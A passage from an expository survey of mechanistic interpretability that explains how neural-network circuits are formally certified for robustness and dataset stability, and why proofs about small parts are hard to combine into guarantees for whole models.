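Larger models have so far been out of reach. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the MLP layer of small networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier work had treated that layer as a black box. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that people have to write each proof by hand. The paper explores whether a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers, could supply the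 structure for a proof. It leaves to future work a better understanding of what the attention heads copy and a formal proof based on that understanding.

### Two kinds of certificate

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves something narrower about larger networks, certifying that a circuit keeps matching its model when the input changes slightly.

A circuit can fail this test even if it matches the model exactly at one input. Suppose a model contains a neuron that computes ReLU(10(x − 1)) and adds the result to the output. At x = 1 the neuron outputs 0, so a circuit without it matches the model exactly. At x = 1.1 the neuron adds 1, so the circuit's output is wrong, but a test at x = 1 alone would miss this error.

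Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same input. They use a *verifier*, a program that calculates limits on a network's output for a range of inputs at once. It has to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

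They compared the results with circuits from an ordinary search, which only checks samples:

| Images | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Components, ordinary | Components, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
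| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits are robust because the search for them accepts no others, so the low figures for ordinary circuits are more informative. Adding a few components prevented the failures, so the ordinary search had removed parts that matter for images close to the tested ones.

Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the replacement values. They keep the input fixed and let the ablated components take any activations they could have on a range of inputs. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found by replacing activations with zero passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found by replacing them with averages. Certification partly addresses the objection that a faithfulness score depends on the replacement value, because the guarantee holds for a range of values.

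Certification also helps in finding minimal circuits. Suppose a circuit has three parts, one carrying B and two carrying A, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of A cancel, so the output is always B. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of A does not. A search that removes one part at a time would therefore keep all three parts, even though the one carrying B is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search can't stop too early if the circuit has to pass both kinds of certification over suitably chosen ranges, because adding parts to a valid circuit then never makes it invalid.

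The guarantee covers a fixed circuit, a chosen set of images, and small changes to those images, within a stated tolerance. It does not cover images that differ more from the chosen ones, or people's labels for the circuit's parts. It is limited to small image classifiers, because verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different problem, the measured instability of circuits when the dataset changes. Their method can be used with any search algorithm:

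1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and search for a circuit in what is left. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Keep a component if it appears in significantly more than a share τ of the circuits, such as 90%.
3. Exclude it if it is absent from significantly more than that share. Otherwise *abstain*, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee holds for up to r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

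r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The reasoning behind it is simple. Changing r examples can affect a run only if at least one of them survives the random deletion, which has probability 1 − pʳ. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most that much. With τ = 0.9, p = 0.99 and r = 50, the largest possible fall is 39.5 percentage points, so a component that appeared in more than 90% of runs would still appear in more than half.

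Anani and colleagues prove that the majority decision about each certified component stays the same, which is weaker than their statement that the certified circuit stays unchanged. A component whose majority falls from 91% to 52% no longer meets the 90% requirement, so if someone repeated the procedure on the changed dataset, the method could abstain and leave that component out. It could also include a component on which it had abstained before. The guarantee is statistical, with 99.9% confidence.

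The guarantees for the main results in GPT-2 small cover 8 to 59 changes, depending on the task. For image models, they cover one change to a set of 50 images. None covers a flaw that all the examples share, such as a collar in every photograph of a dog.

The guarantee also does not cover how well a circuit works, which Anani and colleagues measured separately. On the IOI task, the certified circuit used 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and still got every answer right. On photographs, certified circuits for single categories scored 95% on average, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own category, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. A circuit that beats the model by this much is also not a faithful account of what the model does. The smaller language circuits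 are better evidence that the unstable components were unnecessary, at least on those tasks.

### Do verified circuits add up?

The further premise of Olah and colleagues is trivially true in one sense, because the whole network counts as a circuit and trying every input proves everything about its outputs. The premise is useful only if statements about small parts can be combined into a statement about the whole with much less work than trying every input.

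The transformers that find the largest number are the best evidence that this is possible. By treating the paths through the model separately, Gross and colleagues proved that accuracy was at least 95.3%, using about four million times less computation than trying every input. The proof covers the whole model and every possible input. But when they relied more heavily on their explanation to shorten the proof further, they could guarantee only 70.2%, although the models' actual accuracy was 99.9%.

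Much of the difficulty comes from small errors adding up. Suppose the right answer leads by 2, and an explanation approximates ten parts of the model, each with an error of up to 0.3. If the errors are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total will usually be below 1, which is too small to change the model's answer. But a proof has to allow for all ten errors being in the same direction, which gives a total of 3, so it can't guarantee the answer.

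Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention head. Its attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to the product was accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, people could understand every part of a model well and still be unable to prove much about the whole.

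Circuits can also interact. Suppose two circuits send signals a and b to the same neuron, which computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The neuron outputs 0 both on the texts used to test the first circuit, where a = 0.8 and b = 0, and on those used to test the second, where a = 0 and b = 0.8. Both tests are correct, but on a text that activates both circuits the neuron outputs 0.6, which is not predicted by the account of either circuit. A real interaction of this kind occurs in the bracket circuit. Brackets in a comment are unrelated to the list that follows, but they contribute to the same average and change how the model closes the list.

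Such interactions are likely to be common, because circuits share parts. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine connections, but its two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections in total. Some of these neurons and channels also respond to other things in ordinary code, so even a complete account of how the circuit does its own task leaves out some of what its components do.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured how much of a model can be described without first choosing a task. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of Gao and colleagues' sparse model and used a language model to write short rules for where in a text each weight matters. They tested each rule by setting the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance and apply to no more than half of all positions. Restoring the weight only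 where the rule did not apply could recover no more than 25%.

In the sparse models, which were trained to be readable, 37% of the working weights had a short rule that passed on the text used to write the rules. Only 15% passed reliably on ten new samples of text. In two dense models, the figures on new text were 1.5% and 0.4%. Roughly a quarter of the weights with larger effects passed in the sparse models, and a weight that fails might still have a longer description. But a passing rule identifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

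The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. Gross and colleagues could compare their bounds with the true accuracy because their model's input is four numbers, which can be chosen in only 16.8 million ways. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than six quintillion possible texts of just four tokens. A guarantee also needs an exact definition of a correct output, such as "the largest of four numbers". Nobody has a comparable definition of a helpful or truthful answer.

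Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. These estimates could take into account that unrelated errors tend to cancel, so they might work for larger models. However, they could miss rare inputs on which the errors do not cancel, which a worst-case proof would cover.
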